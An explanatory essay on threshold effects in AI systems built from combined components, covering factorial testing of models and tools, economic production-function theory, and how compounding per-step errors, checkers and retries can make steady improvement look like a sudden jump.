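# Threshold effects and sudden gains in AI systems from combined components

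## What is a threshold effect from combined components?

AI systems in everyday use usually combine a language model, which takes in text and returns text, with data, software tools, checks on its output and rules about what happens next. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) calls this combination a compound AI system and writes it as a function f(L, C, D), where L is the language models, C is the other components and D is the design that connects them.

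A threshold effect from combined components occurs when improving one part of an AI system barely improves the whole until the other parts are good enough, and then improves it quickly. In other cases, the whole might improve in proportion to the part. Where a threshold effect exists, a product can disappoint for years and then become useful within months, and nobody could have predicted the change from the progress of any single part.

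### The five components of a coding agent

All the parts are easy to see in coding agents, which read, change and test software for a person. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an invented task in which the agent must fix a program's login flaw involving an empty password field.

The **model** reads the bug report and proposes what to do. By itself it can only propose. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a bare model has no memory between calls and no means of executing an action. **Tools** let it search the files, open and edit the login code, and run commands. **Data** includes both the code and text from which the model learned and the repository and documentation it receives on the job. **Measurement** is how the agent or its builders check whether an output is right. Here it is a test suite, including one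 test that submits an empty password and checks that the login is refused. **Orchestration** is the set of rules that divide work among model calls or agents, pass results on and determine whether a failed test leads to another attempt.

Each of these is a component, a part that someone can improve separately. Engineers usually ship tools and orchestration together in one piece of software around the model, called the harness or, often, the scaffold.

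Treating the model and the harness as separate is something of an idealisation. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) observes that harness code changes far faster than developers retrain models, so a harness update can alter an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same. It also reports that developers seem to tune some models for a particular harness during training. Harnesses also differ in too many ways to rank on a single scale from worse to better. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, found that one agent (Aider) gives the model no tools and another (SWE-agent) gives it 35. The study treats tools, context handling and loop structure as interdependent choices.

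Two components are *complements* if improving one raises the gain from improving the other, and *substitutes* if it lowers that gain. The login bug can illustrate either case. A test that catches the empty password is much more useful to a model that can interpret the failure message than to one that can't. But if the model writes the correct fix at the first attempt, the test has nothing to catch. The same two components may well be complements at one level of model quality and substitutes at another. The *interaction* between two improvements is the gain from making both minus the sum of the gains from making each alone. It is positive for complements and negative for substitutes.

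A *threshold* is a level of component quality around which the value of the whole system starts to rise much faster. The rise can be steep and still continuous. Calling a gain a *discontinuity* is a stronger claim, because it means the gain was far larger than expected from the earlier trend. AI Impacts, a research group that has collected historical cases, measures discontinuities in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that stands at 600 units and has been gaining two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group records discontinuities of more than ten years and calls those of more than a hundred "large". Its researchers then judge whether the earlier trend was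 clear enough for the departure from it to be meaningful.

The method needs an earlier trend. A quantity that rises above zero for the first time would show an infinite jump, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes such cases as common and mostly uninteresting. A benchmark on which every previous system scored zero therefore cannot show a discontinuity in this sense, even if the first good score is very surprising.

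### Four meanings of "sudden"

A claim of a sudden gain in an AI system may be about its ability, its scores, its usefulness or people's opinion of it. Any one of these can jump without the others changing.

A jump in underlying ability means that a system can now do something its predecessor could not come close to doing under the same conditions. Evaluators infer ability from scores because they cannot observe it directly, so a claim of such a jump is most convincing when scores rise together on several differently built tests and the harness has not changed.

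Scores can jump without any change in the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread in the press was between the 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the weaker harness. GPT-6 Astra's weights were the same in both of its runs, but the system as a whole solved more with the second harness, so whether the extra 37 points count as ability depends on whether one is measuring the model or the system.

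A technology's usefulness can jump while the technology itself improves at an ordinary pace. Ethan Mollick gives the example of digital cameras in *Gradually, then Suddenly* (2024), an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing. Digital cameras remained a niche product until their resolution roughly matched that of a typical Polaroid, then came to dominate the market within a couple of years. Steady gains in resolution were enough because buyers were comparing the new device with an old one, and they switched once the new one compared well. The example is loose evidence, since an AI model transcribed the sales chart for Mollick from an old PDF, and it follows only one quality. It doesn't show whether prices or home computers also had to reach some level at the same time, which is the question that matters for combined components.

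Mollick comes closer to that in a later essay, *The Shape of AI*, where he argues that a system is only as functional as its worst components. He gives the example of slide decks. Language models had been able to condense a book into an outline for more than a year, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Once Google's image generator could draw legible text, the company's NotebookLM application could produce each slide as a picture, which made the existing ability to summarise much more useful.

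AI Impacts gives an economic reason not to expect jumps of this kind. In its hypothetical example, guns are a hundred times more useful if their bullets fly just above 500 metres a second than just below. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, so value for money would hardly change even though speed jumped. AI Impacts offers this as theory and does not claim to know how well the record supports it. The argument also assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is. Camera makers could see what a Polaroid looked like, but the builder of an agent may have no such target.

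Finally, opinion about an AI system can change faster than the system itself. The day before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, OpenAI demonstrated it to a reporter as an incremental update to an existing model, InstructGPT. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) reports that the reception astonished the company. Adoption and opinion both jumped, although the technical step was modest. Mollick describes a case closer to opinion alone. In 2024, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o were level on many benchmarks, yet he and many other users felt that Claude had crossed a threshold in understanding complex language. He concedes that such judgements are often a matter of "experience and vibes", and his evidence is one question about a passage in *Hamlet*. Benchmarks may well have missed a real difference, but one question is not enough to show that they did.

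### The two-by-two test

An experimenter has to vary both components to learn whether they are complements. For a model and a tool, the smallest experiment has four conditions: a weak model and a strong one, each with and without the tool. An ablation that removes the tool from one system and measures the drop in performance covers only two of these conditions, so it shows how much the tool helps that model but not how much it would help another.

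Suppose the four success rates come out as follows.

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Gain in points | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 20% | 10 | 2.25 |
| Strong model | 50% | 69% | 19 | 2.25 |

The tool adds 10 percentage points to the weak model's score and 19 to the strong model's. Replacing the weak model with the strong one adds 40 points without the tool, and making both changes adds 59. That is 9 points more than the sum of the separate gains, so on this scale the model and tool look like complements.

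There is no interaction between the tool and the model when success is measured in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The weak model's odds go from 10/90, or 0.11, to 20/80, or 0.25. The strong model's odds go from 1 to about 2.25 (exactly 2.25 would correspond to a success rate of 69.2%). The tool multiplies the odds by the same factor for both models.

The tool and a stronger model look like substitutes under a third measure, the ratio of success rates, because the tool doubles the weak model's success rate but raises the strong model's by only 38%. The comparison reverses again when failures are counted instead, because the tool removes 11% of the weak model's failures and 38% of the strong model's.

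This problem does not depend on the numbers chosen, and medical statisticians have long dealt with it in trials that give patients one treatment, another, both or neither. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, define interaction on each of the three scales and note that its absence on one implies its presence on another. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states that if both factors affect the outcome, the effect of one will differ across levels of the other on at least one scale. An experimenter who can choose the scale afterwards can therefore always report an interaction.

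If the tool helps the strong model and harms the weak one, the two effects will point in opposite directions on any scale that keeps success rates in order. Otherwise, the choice of scale has to depend on the question. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, recommends absolute differences when the number of people affected matters, and a multiplicative scale when the theory describes stages that act one after another. By the same reasoning, a firm paid per completed task should look at percentage points, since they measure the change in the share of tasks it can bill for. A researcher who wants to know whether the tool works in the same way for every model has more reason to look at odds.

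Percentage points can also mislead anyone tracking a system over time. If a model that already succeeds 95% of the time gets the same tool, with the same factor of 2.25, its success rate rises to 97.7%, a gain of under three points. Measured in points, the tool would seem to complement better models at first and then lose its value as success rates approach 100%, even though it multiplies the odds of success by 2.25 throughout.

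Interactions are also hard to detect in noisy data. With 100 independent tasks in each cell of the table, the standard error of the 9-point interaction is a little over 8 points, so the experiment could easily miss the interaction or estimate it at twice its true size. A conventional 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 690 tasks per cell, or somewhat fewer if all four systems attempt the same tasks. Walter and Belo report the same problem in clinical research, where factorial trials are frequently too small to detect interactions.

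### What would establish a threshold

Even a well-run two-by-two test cannot show a threshold, because it has only two levels of each component. Suppose we add three models of intermediate quality between the weak and the strong one. If the tool's gains across the five models are 10, 12, 14, 17 and 19 points, the model and tool are complements, and the tool's benefit grows steadily with model quality. If the gains are 10, 10, 11, 18 and 19, the benefit jumps between the third model and the fourth. The two-by-two test would give the same results in both cases, because it includes only the weakest and strongest models. Evidence of a threshold therefore requires testing several quality levels, close enough together to show where the jump occurs.

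A study also has to test the components in different combinations. *Pairing Matters* (2026) does this for coding agents by running every selected model with every harness. Comparing one company's complete product with another's changes every component at once. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), a review of 325 experiments with coding tools, argues that estimating a harness's contribution requires changing the harness while holding the model and tasks fixed.

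Experiments should use equal computing budgets with and without a tool. Otherwise, a gain that extra attempts would also have produced may look like an effect of the tool. If using the tool in the table's example doubles the computation per task, the same budget would allow two attempts without it. If attempts are independent and a test can recognise a correct one, two attempts raise the weak model's success rate from 10% to 19%, about the same as with the tool, and the strong model's from 50% to 75%, which is higher than with the tool.

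Equal budgets are hard to arrange. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) gave three harnesses the same instructions, tests and 900-second limit, but capped two of them at 40 turns and left the third uncapped. The experimenters kept this difference on purpose, to compare the harnesses as people would deploy them. The comparison is useful for choosing a product, but less helpful for finding out whether a better harness increases the gain from a better model, since part of any difference may come from the additional turns.

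Last, the experimenters should state which scale they will use before they see the results, and publish the success rate in every cell whichever scale they chose. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a reporting guideline, describes such a layout for medical risks, with separate and joint effects side by side so that readers can assess the interaction on either scale.

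## Why would components raise each other's returns?

Economists studied this question for factories and firms long before coding agents existed. Their theory explains why two improvements might be worth more together than apart, and why improving one thing alone soon stops helping. It needs further assumptions to predict a threshold.

### Changes that pay only together

Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, tried to explain why manufacturers were abandoning mass production for several new practices at once: flexible equipment, many products, an emphasis on quality and a quick response to the market. In their theory these practices are complements, so a firm that adopts one of them has more reason to adopt the rest.

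The mathematical name for this property is supermodularity. For two components, each with a low and a high version, the value f of the whole system is supermodular if

f(high, high) + f(low, low) ≥ f(high, low) + f(low, high).

The inequality holds whenever the interaction between the two components is zero or positive. With more than two components, the condition has to hold for every pair, whatever the state of the other components.

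Milgrom and Roberts' method doesn't require differentiability or convexity, so it works for choices that don't vary smoothly, such as whether a system has a proof checker. It also doesn't need each further improvement to be worth less than the last.

That generality matters because complements can trap a builder who changes one thing at a time. Suppose a coding agent solves 50% of its tasks. A new model, trained to use a different editing tool, solves only 45% in the old harness. The old model also solves 45% in a new harness built around that tool. Together, the new model and new harness solve 70%. Adding the two separate losses would predict 40%, so the interaction is worth 30 points. Yet if one team tests only models and another tests only harnesses, both will reject the new version. When someone later tries both changes together, performance jumps by 20 points, even if neither part has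 improved for a year. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Matrix of Change* credits Milgrom and Roberts with proving more generally that interactions can make it impossible to introduce a complex new system through fully decentralised decisions.

The same reasoning has also reached software. In *Complementaries in the Age of the App*, Klein (2012) called the two economists pioneers for their 1990 and 1995 papers and urged scholars to study how technology, organisation and strategy fit together in the app business.

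However, supermodularity determines only the sign of an interaction. Interactions of 0.01 points and 30 points both satisfy the inequality. Predicting the size requires a specific formula for how the parts combine.

### Multiplying the qualities

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because one of them, the O-rings, malfunctioned at the launch temperature. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name for a production function in which a mistake in any task can ruin the product. Each worker has a quality q, the share of the product's maximum value that survives the worker's part in making it, on average. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who works perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise makes the product worthless, or someone who always takes 5% off its value. Mistakes are independent, and expected output is proportional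 to the product of all the qualities, q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. (Kremer also multiplies by terms for capital, the number of tasks and the value of perfect work, which stay constant here.)

If the five components of an AI system take the place of the workers and each starts at 0.5, together they deliver 0.5⁵, or about 3% of the system's full value. The table shows a builder raising them to 0.9 one at a time.

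| Components already at 0.9 | Output before | Output after raising one more | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 0.056 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.101 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.182 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.146 |
| 4 | 0.328 | 0.590 | 0.262 |

The same upgrade adds about ten times as much output at the end as at the start, because it always multiplies output by 1.8 and by the end there is more output to multiply. Whichever component comes last adds nearly half of the total gain, so an observer could easily credit it with a breakthrough that depended on all five. On a logarithmic scale the five gains are equal and the interaction disappears, just as the tool's effect in the earlier two-by-two example was constant when measured in odds.

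Kremer illustrates the effect with a fall in quality. If quality halves in two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75%. The return to raising quality in every other task also falls by 75%, so people in those tasks have less reason to train, and quality falls further. He shows that when employers can observe skill only imperfectly, each worker's training pays better if others train too, and this effect can be strong enough to allow more than one stable outcome. Kremer was writing about education, but a company building AI tools is in a somewhat similar position when it must spend money before knowing how good next year's models will be.

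The model also predicts that the best workers end up in the same firms, because a firm whose other staff rarely make mistakes will bid the most for another reliable worker. If the same is true of AI components, the strongest AI models will tend to come with the strongest harnesses and tests. That would be another reason not to judge a component by comparing finished products.

As evidence, Kremer lists facts that fit his function. For example, rich countries specialise in complicated products, and secretaries earn more at investment banks. He says that each fact may have several causes. The facts also concern workers and countries, so the multiplication rule is a hypothesis to test for AI systems.

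### Why one improvement runs into diminishing returns

Kremer's function explains why improving one component alone adds little to output, but it doesn't explain why further improvements to that component would have diminishing returns. With four components fixed, output rises linearly with the quality of the fifth, so going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds exactly as much as going from 0.5 to 0.6. The gains stop only because quality cannot exceed 1.

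Other inputs, such as computing speed, have no such maximum. For these, economists often use the constant-elasticity production function. With two inputs A and B, output is

Y = [a·Aʳ + (1 − a)·Bʳ]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here, a is the weight on the first input and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If the weights are equal and σ is 0.5, then r is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/A + 0.5/B).

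When both inputs are 1, output is also 1. If B stays at 1, raising A to 2 lifts output to 1.33, raising it to 3 gives 1.5, 10 gives 1.82 and 100 gives 1.98. As A grows without limit, the term 0.5/A approaches zero and output approaches 2, the same output the builder would get by doubling both inputs.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows that if a group of tasks accounts for a share s of costs and becomes infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. For tasks that make up half of costs, the maximum increase depends on σ as follows.

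| Elasticity of substitution | Most that output can multiply by |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 (no gain) |
| 0.3 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 8 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

When the elasticity is below 1, every task is what Jones and Tonetti call a weak link, meaning that it keeps output finite however good the other tasks become. They calculate that with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise US GDP by only about 2%, because software accounts for about 2% of the economy. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide which hypothesis to test.

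These results depend heavily on the elasticity, and the evidence for it is indirect. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3, citing a review of many studies that favours that value, along with newer estimates of between 0.4 and 0.7. Those studies measure substitution between capital and labour, which they treat as an upper bound on substitution between tasks. They add that computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000 despite enormous growth in computing power, as expected if the elasticity is below 1. None of this evidence measures how easily a better test suite can substitute for a better model.

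Economists often use "complements" to mean inputs with an elasticity below 1, whereas Milgrom and Roberts' definition, like the two-by-two test, requires only a positive interaction. Inputs can interact positively even when their elasticity is above 1. With an elasticity of 2 and equal weights, raising one input from 1 to 4 increases output from 1 to 2.25, and raising both increases it to 4. The joint gain of 3 exceeds the sum of the separate gains, 2.5, so the interaction is positive, but neither input is a bottleneck and either could raise output without limit. An experiment that finds a positive interaction between a model and a tool therefore doesn't show that either is a bottleneck.

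Components may also raise each other's returns because one is used to make another. *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (Jones, 2011) combines weak links with this kind of linkage. About half the value of what firms produce comes from goods they buy from other firms. A 1% productivity gain everywhere therefore adds 1% to output directly, another half a percent through better inputs, a quarter of a percent through the inputs to those inputs, and so on towards a total of 2%. An AI system has similar loops when a model writes the tests that check its successor or generates some of the successor's training data. These loops can pass on flaws as easily as improvements, and their strength is an empirical question.

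### What could add a threshold

Neither formula contains a level of quality at which the system suddenly begins to work. Suppose all five components in the O-ring example improve together from 0.5 to 1 in increments of 0.1. Output rises from 0.031 to 0.078, 0.168, 0.328, 0.590 and finally 1. The curve is steep, and the last increment adds almost nine times as much output as the first. But each increment adds only 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the one before it, and that ratio falls steadily. A 1% improvement in every component raises output by about 5% from any starting level. Longer chains of steps make the curve steeper, but it remains smooth.

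The weak-link model comes closer to a threshold as the improvement spreads to more tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3 and equal cost shares, making half of all tasks infinitely productive multiplies output by 1.35. The factor is 2.7 for 90% of tasks, 3.6 for 95% and 7.2 for 99%. Output has a ceiling until all tasks are infinitely productive. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth is just 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, but income becomes infinite around 2060 if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has.

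Writers disagree about how soon the last weak links will stop limiting growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) finds Jones's reasons for expecting a slow start strong. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects automation to come earlier than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes such bottlenecks.

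A strict minimum rule, under which the system is exactly as good as its worst component, produces a sharper change. The constant-elasticity function approaches this rule as the elasticity approaches zero. The rule also follows if we drop Kremer's assumption that mistakes are independent and suppose instead that the same hard tasks defeat every component. A system of five components at 0.5 then succeeds half the time, instead of 3% of the time. Raising the components to 0.9 one by one adds nothing for the first four upgrades and 0.4 for the fifth, so there is a threshold in the number of good components. Improving only the weakest component gives the opposite pattern, because output rises until that component matches the next weakest and then stops rising.

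Fixed costs of adoption can create a threshold even when the components' contributions simply multiply. Suppose perfect output from the five-component system would be worth $1 million a year to a firm, but using the system requires reorganising work at a cost equivalent to $300,000 a year. The firm has no reason to adopt it until each component reaches about 0.79. At 0.8 the net benefit is roughly $28,000 a year, and at 0.9 it is $290,000. The firm therefore goes from not using the system to using it fully at the break-even point, even though the technology is improving no faster than usual.

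An existing alternative has a similar effect, as with the digital cameras that had to match a Polaroid. Suppose a person does one step of a process at quality 0.6, the other four components are at 0.9, and output is the product of all five. While a model improves from 0.3 to 0.6, the firm keeps the person and output stays at 0.39. Once the model passes 0.6, the firm switches to it, and output rises gradually to 0.59 as the model reaches 0.9. Improving the model therefore doesn't raise output until the model is better than the person.

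Jones and Tonetti prove the equivalent result for a whole economy. Firms hand a task to machines when machines and workers cost the same, so the switch itself adds no growth. The benefit comes later because machines keep improving faster than people, by at least three percentage points a year in the sectors Jones and Tonetti study. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, US private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. That estimate is fragile because it relies on ChatGPT's judgments of which tasks were automated in each decade. When they halve the resulting rate of automation, the machines' minimum estimated advantage in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

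Factory electrification shows how long adoption can take. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, dates the end of that transition to the 1940s and quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called it "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". The delay fits either explanation, since factories had to reorganise to use electric motors well (a fixed cost) and already had working power (a serviceable alternative).

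### Components that do the same job

All of this assumes that the parts do different jobs and that the system needs all of them, but often it doesn't. A model may have learned how to call a software library in training, or it may look the library up with a search tool. If each route works half the time, independently, and either is enough, the system succeeds 75% of the time. Raising one route to 0.9 adds 0.20. If the other route is already at 0.9, the same improvement adds only 0.04. The two routes are substitutes, so improving one reduces the gain from improving the other, which is the reverse of Kremer's case.

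Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a production chain, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. For a language model, however, a second attempt requires only more computation. Suppose that each of five stages succeeds half the time and that a reliable test allows one retry after a failure. Each stage then succeeds 75% of the time, and the whole system succeeds 24% of the time instead of 3%. Without retries, raising one stage's success rate from 50% to 90% adds 2.5 percentage points to the system's success rate. With a retry at that stage only, the same improvement adds 1.5 points, because the retry was already catching some of the failures. With retries at the other four stages only, it adds 12.7 points. Retries therefore substitute for quality in their own stage and complement quality in the other stages, provided that the test can distinguish right answers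 from wrong ones.

If a system can generate many candidates and reliably choose the best, its weakest attempt hardly matters. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, an earlier version of Jones's paper on weak links, describes a similar effect in economics. Consumers can easily substitute one final good for another, so GDP depends disproportionately on the most productive parts of the economy, even though weak links still hold back the production of each good.

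Designers can also work around a weak component. Kremer reports that when McDonald's could neither buy good enough beef in Russia nor import it, the company arranged its own beef production. He adds that firms that do this lengthen their production chain, which exposes them to more breakdowns. Under the O-ring formula, adding a sixth component of quality 0.95 to protect one of quality 0.5 is worthwhile only if it raises the weak component's quality above 0.526. Jones and Tonetti model replacement differently, treating inventions as new procedures for old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, but they have moved from hand tools to an ox and plough to a satellite-guided tractor.

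The simplest way to work around a weak component is to build something less ambitious. Kremer lets firms choose how many tasks their product requires, and finds that those with better workers choose more complicated products. Suppose a simple AI product needs two components and is worth 1 when it works, while an elaborate one needs five and is worth 3. With every component at quality 0.5, the simple product yields 0.25 and the elaborate one 0.09. At 0.9, the simple product yields 0.81 and the elaborate one 1.77. The two break even at a quality of about 0.69. A builder who switches there avoids the range where the elaborate product fails most often, and improving the components adds value about two and a half times as fast just after the switch as just before it.

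## How can steady improvement in the parts look like a jump in the whole?

Kremer's formula multiplies the qualities of different workers or components. The same multiplication applies to the steps of a single task, and a long task can have hundreds of them. A coding agent, for example, has to find the right file, change the right line, run the right tests and read the results correctly. Its step accuracy, the probability of getting one step right, may rise by only a few percentage points while the length of the tasks it can finish grows tenfold.

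### Small errors over many steps

Call the step accuracy p. Suppose that p is the same for every step, that mistakes on different steps are independent, and that the system never repairs a mistake, so a single error ruins the task. A two-step task then succeeds with probability p × p, and a task of H steps with probability pᴴ. To find the number of steps that the system completes half the time, set pᴴ equal to 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides. This gives H × ln(p) = ln(0.5), so

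H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and call H the horizon length. It is measured in steps, whereas a time horizon is measured in hours of skilled human work. A step accuracy of 0.9 gives a horizon of 6.6 steps, 0.99 gives 69 and 0.999 gives 693. Each increase in accuracy makes the horizon about ten times longer, although the first is nine percentage points and the second is less than one. When p is close to 1, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

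The computer scientist Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in a 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" to argue that errors must overwhelm a language model on long outputs. Sinha and colleagues point out that, under these assumptions, small gains in step accuracy also produce large gains in the horizon, the length of task a model can complete. They describe the growth as sharp beyond about 80% step accuracy, but 80% is not a threshold. The curve bends upwards because accuracy cannot exceed 1, and a graph of the horizon against one divided by the error rate would be almost a straight line.

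By the same formula, progress can seem to slow down and speed up at the same time. Suppose the horizon starts at one step and doubles every year. Step accuracy then goes from 0.50 to 0.71, 0.84, 0.92, 0.96 and 0.98, so a test of single steps would show a smaller gain each year. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this could reconcile slowing gains on short tests with the regular doublings in the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

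When the task length is fixed at 100 steps, success rises from 10% to 90% as accuracy on each step goes from 97.7% to 99.9%. Someone who tracks only finished tasks sees a nearly useless system become reliable, while someone who tracks single steps sees a gain of about two points. But that gain requires the error rate per step to fall by a factor of about 22, and the factor is nearly the same for a task of 1,000 steps. If errors halve every year, the rise from 10% to 90% takes about four and a half years. If they halve every two months, it takes nine months. Task length determines when the rise begins, but whether it looks sudden depends on how fast errors fall.

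### Adding a checker and a retry

So far only the model has improved. Suppose the system also has a checker that tests each step (measurement) and a rule that repeats a step once if it fails the check (orchestration). If the checker is perfect and the attempts are independent, a step fails only when both attempts fail. Step accuracy then rises from 0.9 to 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, and the horizon rises from 6.6 steps to 69.

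A weaker model gets much less from the same checker. At a step accuracy of 0.5, the retry raises accuracy to 0.75 but lengthens the horizon only from 1 step to 2.4. At 0.99, it raises accuracy to 0.9999 and lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to about 6,900. Stronger models also need fewer retries, with an average of half an extra attempt per step at 0.5 and a tenth at 0.9.

Taking logarithms removed the interaction in the O-ring example, but it does not do so here. The checker and retry multiply the horizon by 2.4 for the weakest of these models, by about 10 for the middle one and by 100 for the strongest, because a second attempt squares the error rate, which reduces a small rate by a larger factor than a large one. The pattern reverses for single steps, where the retry adds 25 percentage points to the success rate of the model at 0.5 and only 9 to that of the model at 0.9. A team that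 tests its agent on short tasks could therefore conclude that checking matters less as models improve, although it matters more for long tasks.

Real checkers miss some errors and reject some correct results. Let d be the share of wrong results that the checker rejects and f the share of right results that it rejects, and suppose that the system accepts whatever the retry produces. A wrong result is caught and then fixed with probability (1 − p) × d × p. A right result is rejected and then spoiled with probability p × f × (1 − p). The net change in step accuracy is therefore

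p(1 − p)(d − f).

A checker that catches half the errors and raises no false alarms increases step accuracy from 0.9 to 0.945. This extends the horizon to about 12 steps, far short of 69. If the checker also rejects half of the correct results, d equals f and step accuracy stays at 0.9 after the retry.

This is also why retries without a checker do not help. Whether the system repeats every step or steps picked at random, it has no basis for choosing between the first result and the second, so the one it keeps is still right 90% of the time. Repetition can help if the system compares the attempts with each other. Three independent attempts at 0.9 contain at least two right answers 97.2% of the time, so a majority vote would raise the horizon to 24 steps. This works only if the attempts don't share the same mistakes.

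The effect of the number of retries also depends on the quality of the checker, and vice versa. The table gives the horizon for a model with a step accuracy of 0.9, assuming no false alarms.

| Errors the checker catches | One retry | Two retries | Unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Half | 12.3 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 90% | 36 | 59 | 63 |
| All | 69 | 693 | No limit |

With the checker that catches half the errors, a second retry adds only half a step to the horizon, because errors the checker misses are accepted without a retry. With the perfect checker, the second retry adds more than 600 steps. A team that tried adding retries first would see almost no benefit and might well drop the idea, although it would have produced a tenfold gain after the checker improved. The horizon still rises continuously, though steeply, as the checker approaches perfection, with no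 sudden jump at any level of either component.

### Testing the formula with a running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested how well language models carry out long tasks made of very easy steps. They gave a model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running sum. Because the instructions contained both the plan and the necessary knowledge, the model could fail only in carrying out the plan.

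The experimenters tested two families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, in sizes from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All except the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the benefit of size did not seem to diminish, although three or four sizes per family were too few to fit a law. Even the best performer, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

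This result does not fit the formula. A horizon of 15 turns corresponds to a constant step accuracy of about 95.5%, but the model starts near 100%, and even a constant 99% would give 69 turns. Accuracy must therefore fall during the task, and the scores for individual turns show that it does.

The experimenters found two reasons for the fall by editing the conversation history to vary the share of wrong answers. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further when more of the earlier answers were wrong. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it occurs because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more mistakes. Models with over 200 billion parameters almost overcame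 the problem of length but remained prone to self-conditioning.

Self-conditioning cannot shorten the horizon as the paper defines it, because a run fails at its first mistake and the record contains no errors before then. It matters when a system can recover from a mistake. The retry calculation above assumed that the second attempt is as accurate as the first. If the failed attempt instead stays in the model's input and lowers the accuracy of the next one from 0.9 to 0.7, a perfect checker and one retry give a step accuracy of 0.97 and a horizon of 23 steps, a third of the horizon with independent attempts.

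Sinha and colleagues tried several remedies, and those that had the model check itself did poorly. Asking Gemma models to verify their earlier answers helped at first, but the extra text soon filled the space available for input. Qwen3 models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Majority voting improved a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model only marginally, perhaps because its attempts tended to go wrong in the same way. Changing the orchestration to show the model only the most recent turns worked better, because it removed many old mistakes from the input and lengthened the model's runs. This suits a running sum, where the model needs only the last total from earlier turns, but it would fail on a task that depends on details from much earlier.

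Letting the model write out its reasoning before answering, usually called thinking, made the largest difference. At turn 100, Qwen3 models trained to think were equally accurate whether the earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Another test measured the longest list of words that each model could sum correctly in a single turn at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than about six words. DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model built on one of these, managed over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

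These figures use a success rate of 80%, which is stricter than the 50% in the formula. If the formula also held at 80%, GPT-5 would need a step accuracy of about 99.99% and Claude 4 Sonnet about 99.95%. A fivefold difference in length would then come from a difference of 0.04 percentage points, which no ordinary test of single additions could detect. The models may not have added the numbers one at a time, however. A language model could in principle add many numbers in parallel, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with chains of small matrices, whose products are thought to be harder to compute in parallel. Written reasoning again made a large difference, and without it no model could multiply even two matrices.

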